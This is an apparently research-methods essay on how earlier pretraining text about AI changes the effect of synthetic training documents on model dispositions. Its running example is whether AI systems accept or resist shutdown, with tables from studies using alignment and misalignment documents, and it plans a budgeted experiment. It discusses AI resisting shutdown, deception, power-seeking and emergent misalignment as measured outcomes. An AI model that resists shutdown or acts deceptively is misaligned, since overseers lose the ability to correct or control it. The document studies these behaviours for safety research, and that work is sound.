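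A researcher could apply the method to shutdown by finding stories in which AI systems comply, rewriting the endings so that the systems resist, and retraining. If the new checkpoint accepted shutdown less often, the original stories must have contributed to its acceptance. A null result would be harder to interpret. Nadkarni and colleagues edited stretches of only 150 or 500 training steps, all early in pretraining, when the models were learning facts quickly. A disposition may build up over trillions of tokens, so editing one short stretch might hardly affect it. Filtering the corpus from the start avoids this problem but requires pretraining a new model.

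### Why nobody outside can replay a secret run

Exact replay requires a checkpoint, the data in their original order, and the training code with all its settings. It also requires the state of the optimizer, which keeps running averages from earlier updates and uses them to calculate the next one. Restarting without these averages changes the first updates even if the data are the same.

Small details can undermine a replay even when the developer publishes everything. The published settings for OLMo 2's midtraining gave one term in the training objective a weight of 10⁻⁵, but Banaei and colleagues found that the code used 10⁻⁴. They also found that the default download of OLMo 2 1B was not the endpoint of any of its three midtraining runs, so they had to load specific checkpoints.

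Replaying the same data doesn't necessarily reproduce the same weights, either. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated identical stretches of training, which they attribute to how the work is divided among GPUs. Across three reruns of the 7-billion-parameter model on unedited data, scores on the MMLU questions had a standard deviation of 3.7 points. They therefore repeated both the edited and unedited runs, and any study that uses replay should do the same.

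Open-weight developers typically release the final weights but not the ordered data, the training code or the optimizer state. No known method can recover a whole corpus from the weights, and a general description of the data doesn't help much either. Islam and Zaman note that Meta's report on the first Llama listed its data sources and their proportions, while later Llama reports did not provide an equivalent breakdown. Even the first report doesn't provide the exact sequence of text, so only the developer can rerun Qwen's or Llama's training with the shutdown stories removed.

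In ordinary continued pretraining, a researcher working with OLMo can draw replay data from the model's own training mix. For Qwen, they have to use public web text, which may differ from what Alibaba used and may itself change the model's behaviour. Giving the same replay data to the target and control copies keeps the comparison fair, but it doesn't ensure that either copy behaves as it would have with the original text.

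### How far an open model can stand in for a secret one

Xu and colleagues write that fully open models still trail open-weight ones in capability. The gap can be small at a given size. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B scores 96.2 on the MATH benchmark and 86.4 on MMLU, compared with 95.4 and 88.8 for Qwen 3 32B. But other models have since overtaken both, and the most detailed replay experiments so far used OLMo models with only 1 or 7 billion parameters. As with the smallest model in the charter study, a null result in OLMo 2 1B would be weak evidence about a larger model.

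Cost also limits replay. Training OLMo 3 32B, including post-training, took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, and Ai2 puts the cost of that run at $2.75 million. Banaei and colleagues could afford to rerun 50 billion tokens of midtraining on a much smaller model, but not the 4 trillion tokens that came before.

Suppose the shutdown stories raise acceptance by 12 points in both OLMo and Qwen, and a careful search of OLMo's corpus finds very few similar stories. The OLMo result suggests that the new stories can work without much direct prior exposure, so there is less reason to attribute the effect in Qwen to similar stories in its unpublished corpus. Qwen may still have trained on many such stories, however. That exposure might have made the new stories less effective while Qwen's greater capability made them more effective, resulting in the same 12-point increase.

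If the models show different effects, the cause is just as hard to trace. If the effect is 12 points in Qwen and zero in OLMo, testing both models on an invented concept can help show whether Qwen simply learns more readily from documents, but it can't show what Qwen's corpus contains.

Even for fully open models, a corpus search can only measure the exposure each model already has. Amber and Crystal differ in many kinds of text, and a later OLMo checkpoint has trained on more text of every kind, not just more shutdown stories.

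## Setting prior exposure by experiment

A researcher who can afford to pretrain models can set prior exposure directly. They pretrain two models on corpora that are identical except that one includes a collection of shutdown stories and the other has ordinary text in their place. They then make two copies of each model, train one on the target documents and the other on control documents, and test all four.

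Let Y be the rate at which a copy accepts shutdown. The first index is 1 if the model had the earlier stories and 0 if it didn't, and the second is 1 if the copy trained on the target documents. The interaction is

(Y11 − Y10) − (Y01 − Y00)

The first bracket is the within-model contrast in the exposed model, and the second is the same contrast in the unexposed model. Suppose, as in the first example of effect modification, that the target documents raise acceptance from 80% to 85% in the exposed model and from 20% to 45% in the unexposed one. The interaction is (85 − 80) − (45 − 20) = −20 points, so the documents' effect is 20 points smaller in the exposed model. Because the researcher decided which model got the earlier stories and kept everything else the same, this difference must come from the stories or from chance.

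### Removing AI from the pretraining data

Tice and colleagues ran the closest existing version of this experiment. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For some models, they first used a blocklist to remove most text about AI. The blocklist flagged any document that contained a term such as "OpenAI" or "HAL 9000", or that mentioned an intelligent machine and contained a negative word such as "kills" or "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the midtraining data, which the researchers replaced with repeats of unflagged documents.

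They also had language models write documents in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the aligned action in the alignment documents and the misaligned action in the misalignment documents. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens for the models trained on them.

The test had 4,174 of the two-choice scenarios described earlier. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of them from articles and podcasts about AI safety. Each of these had about 2,800 alignment documents and about as many misalignment documents describing AI systems in similar situations. The other 1,503 scenarios came from a textbook and had no such documents. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

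| Training data | Article questions | Held-out textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% |
| Ordinary, plus misalignment documents | 50.8% | 40.1% |
| Ordinary, plus alignment documents | 9.2% | 5.9% |
| Filtered, plus alignment documents | 4.2% | 4.0% |

The misalignment documents raised the rate only on the questions they were written for. The alignment documents lowered it about as much on held-out questions as on the others, so the model had learned more than the answers to particular scenarios.

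#### Computing the interaction

Four of these rows make up the two-by-two design, with the ordinary corpus as the exposed condition. On the article questions, the interaction is (9.2 − 44.7) − (4.2 − 30.9) = −8.8 points. Because the outcome is now misaligned choices, a negative value means the alignment documents helped more in the exposed model. Equivalently, the documents narrowed the gap between the two corpora from 13.8 points to 5.0.

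Tice and colleagues call the filtered and unfiltered models trained on alignment documents comparable, and conclude that filtering isn't worth the effort. They are comparing final rates, which can be close even when the documents had quite different effects, because the models started far apart.

These two models were trained on the documents from the start of pretraining, alongside the AI text in the ordinary corpus rather than after it. In other runs, the researchers added alignment documents only in midtraining, or only in continued pretraining after midtraining. The runs that added them only in continued pretraining best match a test of prior exposure.

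| When the model got the alignment documents | Ordinary corpus | Filtered corpus | Interaction | Interaction on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.2% | 4.2% | −8.8 | −16.0 |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 2.3% | −10.1 | −14.4 |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.9% | 2.8% | −15.7 | −18.8 |

All six interactions are negative, but the filtered model had less room to improve because of the floor effect discussed earlier. The results are mixed when measured by the odds of a misaligned choice. When the documents were present throughout, they cut the odds on the article questions by a factor of 8 in the ordinary model and 10 in the filtered one, so the filtered model improved more. On the held-out questions, the factors were 10 and 7. With continued pretraining, the ordinary model improved more on both scales and both sets of questions, but that result depends on rates of 0.9%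 and 2.8%, where a small error changes the odds a lot.

Position bias may also have enlarged the interaction. The baseline model, trained on the ordinary corpus, was the most inclined to favour an option because of its position. Averaging over both orders of the options pulls such a model's score toward 50%, so 44.7% may overstate its preference for misaligned actions.

After identical post-training, the interaction for continued pretraining was −0.8 points when the prompt contained only the question and −9.7 points when the prompt first told the model that it was an AI assistant. Each estimate has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points if we treat the reported errors as independent. Those errors cover only differences in prompt wording. Whether prior exposure matters to the finished assistant therefore seems to depend on whether the prompt tells the model that it is an AI assistant.

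#### What the filter changed

The blocklist removed a lot of text that had little to do with how AI systems behave. Tice and colleagues accepted many false alarms because they wanted it to catch all 230 examples of AI misalignment or similar conflict in a labelled sample. "Machine learning" and "transformers" were among the most common triggers, and the blocklist flagged a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on networking. The filtered model's training data therefore lacked some ordinary writing about science and software and repeated other documents. Either difference could have affected how the model responded to the alignment documents. The blocklist may also have missed AI stories unlike those in the sample.

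A more basic limitation is that the ordinary text about AI made the models more misaligned, while the added documents had the opposite effect. The experiment therefore tests whether the documents work in a model trained on a lot of opposing text, not in one already trained on plenty of similar text, where saturation could hide an effect. Testing the second case would require training some models on alignment documents early in pretraining, then on either more alignment documents or control documents at the end.

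### Early or late insertion

The continued-pretraining models also show how much is lost by adding documents only at the end of training, as most alignment studies do. These models were trained on another billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half from midtraining replay data. Models given alignment documents throughout training were trained on 5.5 billion synthetic tokens, eleven times as many. This table gives misaligned choices on the article questions for models trained on the ordinary corpus.

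| When the model got the alignment documents | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% |
| Midtraining only | 6.0% | 24.2% |
| Continued pretraining only | 0.9% | 15.2% |

Before post-training, inserting the documents later worked better. Post-training then undid more of the gains from late insertion than from early insertion, and the model that had the documents throughout ended with a slightly better result than the others. The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the base models' prompts included a statement that they were AI systems and the post-trained models' prompts here did not. With the line "You are an AI assistant" added, the three treated models scored 12.4%, 20.2% and 14.4%, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

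Tice and colleagues conclude that late insertion is effective and that developers may not need to start at the beginning of training. The 2-point difference between 13.2% and 15.2% supports this, but the midtraining result is hard to reconcile with it. The midtraining model was trained on the same 500 million synthetic tokens as the continued-pretraining model, but slightly earlier and spread more thinly. It ended 9 points worse, for reasons nobody has explained.

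Timing mattered even more for the misalignment documents. Models trained on them only in midtraining or continued pretraining still chose the misaligned action about 45% of the time after post-training. The rate for the model trained on them throughout was 26.9%, lower than the 34.9% for the model never trained on them. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. If so, a continued-pretraining experiment could be wrong about even the direction of a document's lasting effect on a model trained on it from the start.

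#### Synthetic Persona Pretraining

Late insertion did worse in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, August 2026). In this study, a language model wrote short first-person comments on about 10% of the documents in a 500-billion-token corpus. Each comment responds to the document in light of a constitution, a list of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty and harm. For example, a comment on a manipulative advertisement might object to the manipulation and cite the relevant article. The comments average 53 tokens and make up about 0.55% of the training text. A special marker comes before each comment and later opens the assistant's turns in conversation.

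The researchers pretrained four models with 3 billion parameters each. One trained on no comments, one on comments throughout, one on comments only in a final stage, and one on comments both throughout and in the final stage. This is another two-by-two experiment, but this time the earlier exposure and the later intervention use the same kind of text. The early-only and late-only models trained on the same comments, so the dose was equal.

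After identical post-training, the researchers tested the models on moral dilemmas that neither the comments nor the post-training had targeted. The model with comments throughout chose a risky action 18 points less often than the model with none. The late-only model did no better than the model with none. Late comments also did little to improve the model's ability to choose actions consistent with the constitution. They were enough to protect against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to comply with harmful requests. On that measure, the late-only model matched or beat the model with comments throughout.

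The base models give limited evidence of the interaction that the filtering experiment couldn't measure. In the model pretrained with the comments throughout, the final stage cut risky choices from 67.1% to 56.9%. It had little effect in the model pretrained without them. The interaction is therefore about −10 points, the opposite of what saturation would predict, because earlier exposure to similar text made the late text more effective. One explanation is that the late comments strengthened a character the model had already learned but could not create one. By the end of post-training, however, the model with both early and late comments did about as well on the dilemmas as the one with only early comments, so the interaction had largely disappeared.

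The model with no comments was the least misaligned on dilemmas about whether an AI system resists human changes to its behaviour or objectives, which is discouraging for anyone studying shutdown. The advantage of early comments came mainly from other categories, such as deception and power-seeking.

#### Why the two studies differ

Having less late training data can't explain the difference. Tice and colleagues' late models trained on a fraction of the synthetic text used for their early model and still improved a great deal. Minder and colleagues' late-only model trained on all the comments used for their early model.

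A likelier reason is that the added text closely resembled the test. Tice and colleagues wrote documents from the test questions, and even the held-out questions had the same format, the same author and similar risks. Fiction, including classic novels rewritten to give the hero a kind AI companion, worked much less well than these scenario documents, even though the rewritten novels contained more tokens. Comments on web pages resemble a dilemma about an AI system's conduct even less. Late training may be enough to teach a model what AI systems do in a familiar kind of situation, while broader values need to develop alongside the rest of what the model learns.

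Post-training could also be responsible. Minder and colleagues rewrote the assistant's answers in their post-training data to match the comments' style and to cite the constitution. When they used the original answers instead, the early model lost most of its advantage on the dilemmas. Tice and colleagues used a standard post-training mix whose safety examples mostly concern misuse by users, not AI systems that deceive or seek power. Their early documents might have had a larger lasting advantage if the post-training had suited them.

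The obvious next experiment is to train versions of the same model with each set of documents inserted early or late in training, and to run both evaluations on every version. Until someone does that, the disagreement can't be attributed to timing alone, because the two studies also differ in their documents, post-training and evaluations.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that the best time depended on the sampling method. The researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and introduced rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals after 0%, 20% or 60% of training. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when the interventions began at 20% or 60%. With a search method that avoids continuations likely to be harmful, starting at 0% was best. Later starts also meant less safety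 text in total, so these results don't separate the effect of timing from that of dose.

### One run in each cell

Tice and colleagues trained each model once. The cost of a full run, about 20,000 GPU-hours or $35,000, ruled out repeats with other random seeds. They cite evidence that training is fairly stable across seeds, but an interaction is more vulnerable to this noise than a simple contrast because it combines four scores. If each score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of σ, and the four vary independently, the standard error of the interaction is

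√(σ² + σ² + σ² + σ²) = 2σ

With σ = 3 points, that is 6 points, and an interaction of −8.8 could easily be due to chance. Nobody has measured σ for these models. The late-insertion results should be somewhat less noisy, because the treated and untreated copies share a pretrained checkpoint and some of its peculiarities cancel. Minder and colleagues' confidence intervals also omit variation between seeds.

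The large main effect of the alignment documents is less vulnerable to this problem, because σ would have to be implausibly large for a fall from 44.7% to 9.2% to be chance. It is less clear whether the effect extends to how models behave as agents, since these models only chose between two written actions and were too small for tests that require planning or tools. OpenAI's larger test of the same kind of documents found no significant average difference when the model acted as an agent. A factorial experiment can therefore measure precisely how prior exposure changes a model's answers to such questions and still predict poorly how it changes the model's behavior as an agent.

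### Whether smaller runs would settle it

The four cells require only two large pretraining runs, because the researcher can make both copies of each model from the same checkpoint. In Tice and colleagues' setup, continued pretraining adds a billion tokens to 550 billion, so it takes about 40 GPU-hours if compute scales with the number of tokens.

Smaller models take even less compute. Minder and colleagues report 790 GPU-hours to pretrain a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, and 6,300 for their 3-billion-parameter model on 500 billion. A researcher could therefore pretrain twelve pairs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, each pair with its own seed, using the compute for one of Tice and colleagues' full runs. With σ = 3 points again, the standard error of the average interaction would be 6/√12, or 1.7 points, which is small enough to detect an interaction of 5 points.

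Small models may not show the effect at all. In the smaller of Minder and colleagues' two setups, early comments reduced risky choices by 2.2 points, compared with 18.2 in the larger. The larger setup had both more parameters and more training tokens, so we can't tell which was responsible. If the documents have no effect on either the exposed or the unexposed model, the interaction will be zero even if larger models would show one.

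The small setup does have scores for all four cells on the constitution test, where guessing gives 25%:

| | No late comments | Late comments |
|---|---|---|
| **No early comments** | 26% | 28% |
| **Early comments** | 37% | 36% |

The interaction is (36 − 37) − (28 − 26) = −3 points. Higher scores are better here, so this leans toward saturation, unlike the result for the larger base models. But the late comments hardly changed the score in either row, and a 3-point difference from single runs is weak evidence.

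Small factorial runs can still answer part of the question if the researcher chooses an outcome that the small model can learn. A pilot should confirm that the target documents change this outcome in an unexposed model. As in a dose series, recording the probability of each answer can show a shift too small to change which answer the model chooses. The researcher should then repeat the experiment with two or three larger model sizes and check whether the interaction keeps its sign.

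When pretraining runs take little compute, researchers can also add the earlier text deliberately instead of filtering it out. Some models could be trained on stories in which AI systems accept shutdown, others on stories in which they resist it, and others on stories that never mention it, all in the same amount and at the same points in pretraining. Training some copies of each model on the target documents and others on the control documents would show separately how supporting and opposing text change the effect, which a blocklist can't do because it removes both.

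A researcher with a new set of documents can start without pretraining a model, because Tice and colleagues released theirs. The researcher can download the ordinary and filtered versions and continue training each one separately on shutdown stories and on matched controls. By the same rough proportion, these four runs would take about 160 GPU-hours. Repeating them with different document orders would measure the noise from continued pretraining, but not from pretraining itself, because only one model exists for each corpus.

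## Combining the controls on a limited budget

Pretraining a single model cost Tice and colleagues about $35,000. A researcher can combine most of the controls that work on downloaded models in one study of the shutdown stories for a few thousand dollars.

### The full study

The study uses four base models of roughly similar size: Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 3 7B. The researcher can search OLMo's training corpus, but the other three corpora are secret. Each model has four arms, or experimental conditions: no added text, matched control documents, target documents and opposite documents. The no-text arm is the untouched checkpoint, so it needs no training. Each of the other arms needs three runs with different random seeds, so the main comparison takes 4 models × 3 arms × 3 seeds = 36 runs.

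| Part of the study | Models | What the copies train on | Seeds | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 4 | Matched control, target or opposite documents | 3 | 36 |
| Dose series | 2 | Three smaller doses of target documents | 3 | 18 |
| Invented concept | 1 | Target or matched control documents about Orvantil | 3 | 6 |

The dose series uses Qwen and OLMo and has five points. Control documents replace any target documents left out at each dose, so the main comparison already supplies the lowest and highest points. For the invented concept, three copies of Qwen train on documents in which Orvantil follows a made-up procedure for handing over its work before it stops. Three more copies train on documents about Orvantil that never mention shutdown.

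An arm trained on ordinary web text would take 12 more runs. This plan omits it because the matched documents already control for extra training.

### Tokens and cost

Researchers who often use synthetic document finetuning have had good results with about 9,600 documents, or 20.5 million tokens, per run. Li and colleagues used 41 million tokens and four seeds. The charter experiments by Baines and colleagues give some idea of what such doses can do. This is how often Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned on examples that fitted both motives, followed the charter when it conflicted with profit:

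| Dose | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 18% | 21% | −3 points |
| 5 million | 39% | 29% | 10 points |
| 19 million | 49% | 18% | 31 points |
| 50 million | 65% | 22% | 43 points |

Each figure comes from one training run, so the first two differences may be noise. A top dose of 20.5 million tokens looks reasonable, with smaller doses of about 7, 2 and 0.8 million. If a pilot shows no effect at 7 million, the researcher should raise all the doses.

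Adding an equal amount of replay data brings each run to 41 million tokens. Some researchers leave out the replay data because the model then brings up the documents' claims more readily. Leaving it out helps when the aim is to make a model act on a false fact, but here it could exaggerate the documents' influence on ordinary behaviour.

Tinker, a training service from Thinking Machines, charges by the token. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists Qwen3 8B at $0.44 per million training tokens. This is only a rough guide, because the other models have their own prices and may not all be on Tinker. For a model to write documents and grade answers, *Anthropic API Pricing at a Glance* (Finout, 2026) lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with half off for batches.

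| Item | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing five sets of documents | 102.5 million | $513 |
| Trying five learning rates in each of four models | 820 million | $361 |
| Training the 60 copies | 2.46 billion | $1,082 |
| Instruction training, once per model | 400 million | $176 |
| Grading 64,000 answers | 64 million | $64 |

The total is about $2,200, excluding failed runs, prompts for the writing model and generation of the answers. The prompts should be cheap, since every prompt can reuse the same description of the invented world and Anthropic charges $0.10 per million tokens for cached input to Sonnet 5.5. Having the writing model revise each document would roughly double the cost in the first line. Huynh estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw GPU time for small models, so someone who can manage their own GPUs might do the $1,600 of training for $400 to $800.

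The cost listed for instruction training is based on a shortcut called grafting. The researcher trains one copy of the base model on the documents and another on instructions, then adds both weight changes to the original. Baines and colleagues found this a good proxy in early experiments. Without grafting, giving 100 million tokens of instruction training to all 60 copies, and to three copies of each untouched checkpoint, would cost about $3,200 instead of $176. But with grafting, what the model learned from the documents can't affect the instruction training, so it's worth running the two stages in sequence for at least one model to check that the main result holds.

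### What adapters may change

Tinker's prices are for low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to each weight matrix W. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* gives the formula as

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

Here A and B are narrow matrices, r is their rank, and α sets the scale. At rank 32, adapters on all the weight matrices of Llama 3.1 8B have about 90 million trainable parameters, or 1% of the model.

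Experiments disagree about how much this restriction matters. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) reports that adapters learned substantially less than full fine-tuning, including in continued pretraining on about 20 billion tokens, but preserved other abilities better. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) attributes this apparent trade-off to testing each method at only one learning rate. With several rates, the paper always found a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that beat LoRA on both learning and forgetting. Thinking Machines found that the two methods performed equally on small and medium post-training datasets, as long as the adapters covered all layers and the learning rate was about ten times higher than for full fine-tuning.

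The shutdown study uses about a thousandth of those 20 billion tokens, so adapters probably have enough capacity. If they didn't, learning would slow at high doses, and the flattening curve could be mistaken for saturation from earlier text. Even when they perform equally well, adapters and full fine-tuning may produce different models. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the structure of the weight matrices in very different ways. Six full fine-tuning runs on one model, three with target documents and three with control documents, would show whether the main effect depends on the method.

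Training on documents can also damage a model's output, whichever method the researcher uses. Some models no longer end their answers properly and instead continue with random tokens or text resembling a web page. In one team's experiments, this happened in 2% to 10% of answers from gpt-oss-120b and almost never in Kimi K2.5. Both models had already been post-trained, so the problem may be smaller when instruction training follows the document training.

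The damage can also be harder to detect. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues that many models trained to have a particular trait for research behave abnormally in other ways. When Baines and colleagues tested GLM-4.5-Air after training it on charter documents, profit documents or unrelated text, its preferences were less coherent and more sensitive to the order of the options, but its MMLU score had hardly changed. The study therefore needs to measure broken answers and order sensitivity in every arm.

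### What to buy first

Researchers can commit to the 60 runs in stages. In the order below, each step can rule out an explanation that, if true, would make the later steps a waste of money.

| Step | New runs | Training cost so far | Explanation it can eliminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Test the untouched checkpoints | 0 | $0 | The test has no room for improvement, or the model can't handle it |
| 2. Train one model on matched, target and opposite documents | 9 | $162 | Extra training, writing style or general subject caused the change |
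| 3. Add an invented concept in that model | 6 | $271 | Documents can only strengthen what the model already learned |
| 4. Repeat step 2 in a fully open model | 9 | $433 | The effect needs many similar stories in the earlier training data |
| 5. Add two more families | 18 | $758 | The effect is peculiar to the first models |
| 6. Add the smaller doses | 18 | $1,082 | One unlucky choice of dose hid or exaggerated the effect |

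Step 4 rules out its explanation only if the stories have the intended effect and a careful search of the corpus finds few similar ones. Researchers who can afford only nine runs could use OLMo for step 2, which would give them both matched controls and a searchable corpus.

Before step 2, it makes sense to try the documents on an already post-trained model. Baines and colleagues skipped this cheap check on their first attempt and wasted working hours and GPU time. They also recommend building the test around an adjustable quantity. In their test, they set the price of each crew so that the control model chose the charter about as often as profit. In a shutdown scenario, the quantity could be how much work the AI system would lose. The researcher can adjust this until acceptance of shutdown is near 50%, then use the same scenarios for every arm.

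Easy test cases, fixed in advance, can catch a badly designed scenario. In the first version of the charter, the rules sometimes left several crews eligible, and models then picked the cheapest, so the test couldn't fully separate following the charter from saving money. The shutdown test could similarly be misread, because a model that misses the shutdown message will keep working and appear to resist, and one that can't work out how to interfere will appear to comply. The easy cases should check that the model notices the message and can identify which tools would stop the shutdown.

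### The analysis

The researcher should choose one main outcome and one main contrast before training any copies. Here the outcome, measured after instruction training, is the share of new scenarios in which the model, described only as "an AI assistant", lets its operator switch it off. The contrast is the target score minus the matched-control score, averaged over the four models.

#### How many seeds

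Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 on the same test. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they made to the data or recipe. Safety scores can vary as much. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across five runs that differed only in their seeds.

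To detect a difference Δ between two arms with 90% probability at the 5% significance level, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that each arm needs about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28)σ/Δ)²

runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds. In their experiment σ was 4.4 points. At that level of noise, three seeds per arm can detect an effect of about 12 points in one model, or 6 points in the average of four.

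The noise between runs could be larger. Baines and colleagues trained four control copies of Gemma 3 27B on different amounts of unrelated text. The copies followed the charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time, in order from the least text to the most. The rates show no steady trend, so much of the variation is probably noise. Their standard deviation is 7.7 points, which would raise the smallest detectable effect in one model to about 20 points. The researcher should therefore estimate σ from the nine runs in step 2 before deciding how many seeds the later steps need.

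#### Test items and training runs

Each of those four rates came from 3,000 decisions, so the uncertainty from testing only a sample of the possible scenarios was about 1 point. Testing more scenarios would have reduced that uncertainty but not the variation between runs.

Suppose three target copies accept shutdown 52%, 60% and 56% of the time, and three control copies accept it 41%, 45% and 46% of the time. The difference in means is 12 points. If each copy gave 1,000 answers and we treated every answer as independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 9.5 to 14.5 points. If we instead treated each of the six runs as one data point, it would be about 4 to 20 points. Only the second interval accounts for how the results might vary if the models were trained again.

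The researcher can separately estimate uncertainty from the scenarios by repeatedly resampling them while keeping the trained copies fixed. All the copies answer the same scenarios, so the calculation should subtract scores scenario by scenario. As *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains, this cancels noise that the copies share, such as some scenarios being harder than others. The evalstats software the paper describes gives no statistics for fewer than 15 data points, so a study with four families and three seeds can't rely on standard formulas alone.

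*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) recommends a hierarchical model for nested data. For the shutdown study, it could be

log-odds of acceptance = a_m + b_m × target + scenario + run

where a_m is the control level in model m and b_m is the effect of the target documents, with target equal to 1 for target copies and 0 for controls. The last two terms allow for hard scenarios and unusual training runs. The b_m of models in one family vary around a family average, and the family averages vary around an overall average. The method pulls noisy estimates toward these averages, which is called partial pooling. Because each family here has only one model, the analysis can't separate differences between families from differences between models. Doing so would require at least a second model in some families. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*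 (2025) describes a simpler alternative by Miller, which uses ordinary averages and adjusts their standard errors for related test items.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, show why each model should be trained with more than one random seed. They trained 12 open models from four families on insecure code, compared each with a copy trained on secure code, and looked for emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. Two models showed it with both seeds and three with only one. They evaluated over a million answers, but with a single seed per model they could still have misclassified those three.

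They also found that models that started out better aligned deteriorated more (r = −0.60). The shutdown study has too few models for a similar comparison that uses each model's baseline as a stand-in for prior exposure. With only four models, a correlation of that size would appear by chance about 40% of the time.

#### Many outcomes

If the study has ten secondary outcomes and the documents have no effect on any of them, the probability of at least one result below p = 0.05 is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, assuming the tests are independent. The Holm correction keeps this probability to at most 5%. The researcher sorts the ten p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The main contrast stays outside this list because the researcher chose it in advance.

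### What the results could mean

| Pattern | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown stories work, but documents about the invented procedure don't | The documents may strengthen an existing disposition without being able to create one | Whether the model can recall the procedure, and follow it when the prompt explains it |
| The invented procedure works, but shutdown stories don't | Earlier text may have used up the effect or may oppose the stories | The baseline and a larger dose |
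| The effect appears in one family only | That model's earlier text or training recipe may matter | Whether the gap exceeds the noise, and whether the other models learned the documents |
| Target and opposite documents raise acceptance equally, and matched documents don't | Bringing up shutdown matters more than what the stories claim about it | Whether the model has become better at recognising the test |
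| All three kinds of document raise acceptance equally | Extra training, style or general subject is enough | An arm trained on ordinary text |
| There is no effect, and the untouched model accepts shutdown 95% of the time | The test has a ceiling | Harder scenarios |
| There is no effect from a baseline near 50%, though the model recalls the stories | At this dose, the stories taught a fact without changing behaviour | A larger dose or full fine-tuning |
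| The effect disappears after instruction training | Later training overrode it | A different instruction mix |
| Acceptance rises along with broken answers | Damage may look like compliance | Easy questions and a lower learning rate |

Without a matched-control arm, the fourth and fifth patterns look the same, as they did in OpenAI's written tests. On the multiple-choice questions, all three OpenAI models scored much higher than Tice and colleagues' models, so a ceiling effect may have reduced the differences among the OpenAI models.

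### Questions for a published study

These questions can help a reader judge whether prior exposure, or something else, might explain a published result:

1. Does the main comparison use copies of the same base model, or two models with different pasts?
2. How did the untouched model score, and could that score have moved in both directions?
3. Did the control documents share the target documents' subject, style and length?
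4. How many times did the researchers train each condition? Baines and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly used one seed, so their 31-point difference is more convincing than their 10-point one.
5. Do the error bars cover variation between training runs, or only between test questions?
6. Did the researchers measure behaviour, or only what the model says it knows and prefers?
7. Could a model get a good score without having the disposition? In another experiment, Baines and colleagues taught models an invented version of Python. Scores rose on problems whose reference solutions used certain new rules, but the models had found workarounds that avoided those rules.
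8. Did the target copies give more broken answers than the controls?
9. Does the effect survive later training on conversations?
10. If the study claims that documents can create a disposition, did it test an invented concept or a model pretrained without similar text?
11. How many developers' models did it test, and does it report the result for each one?
12. Which outcome did the researchers choose before they saw the results?
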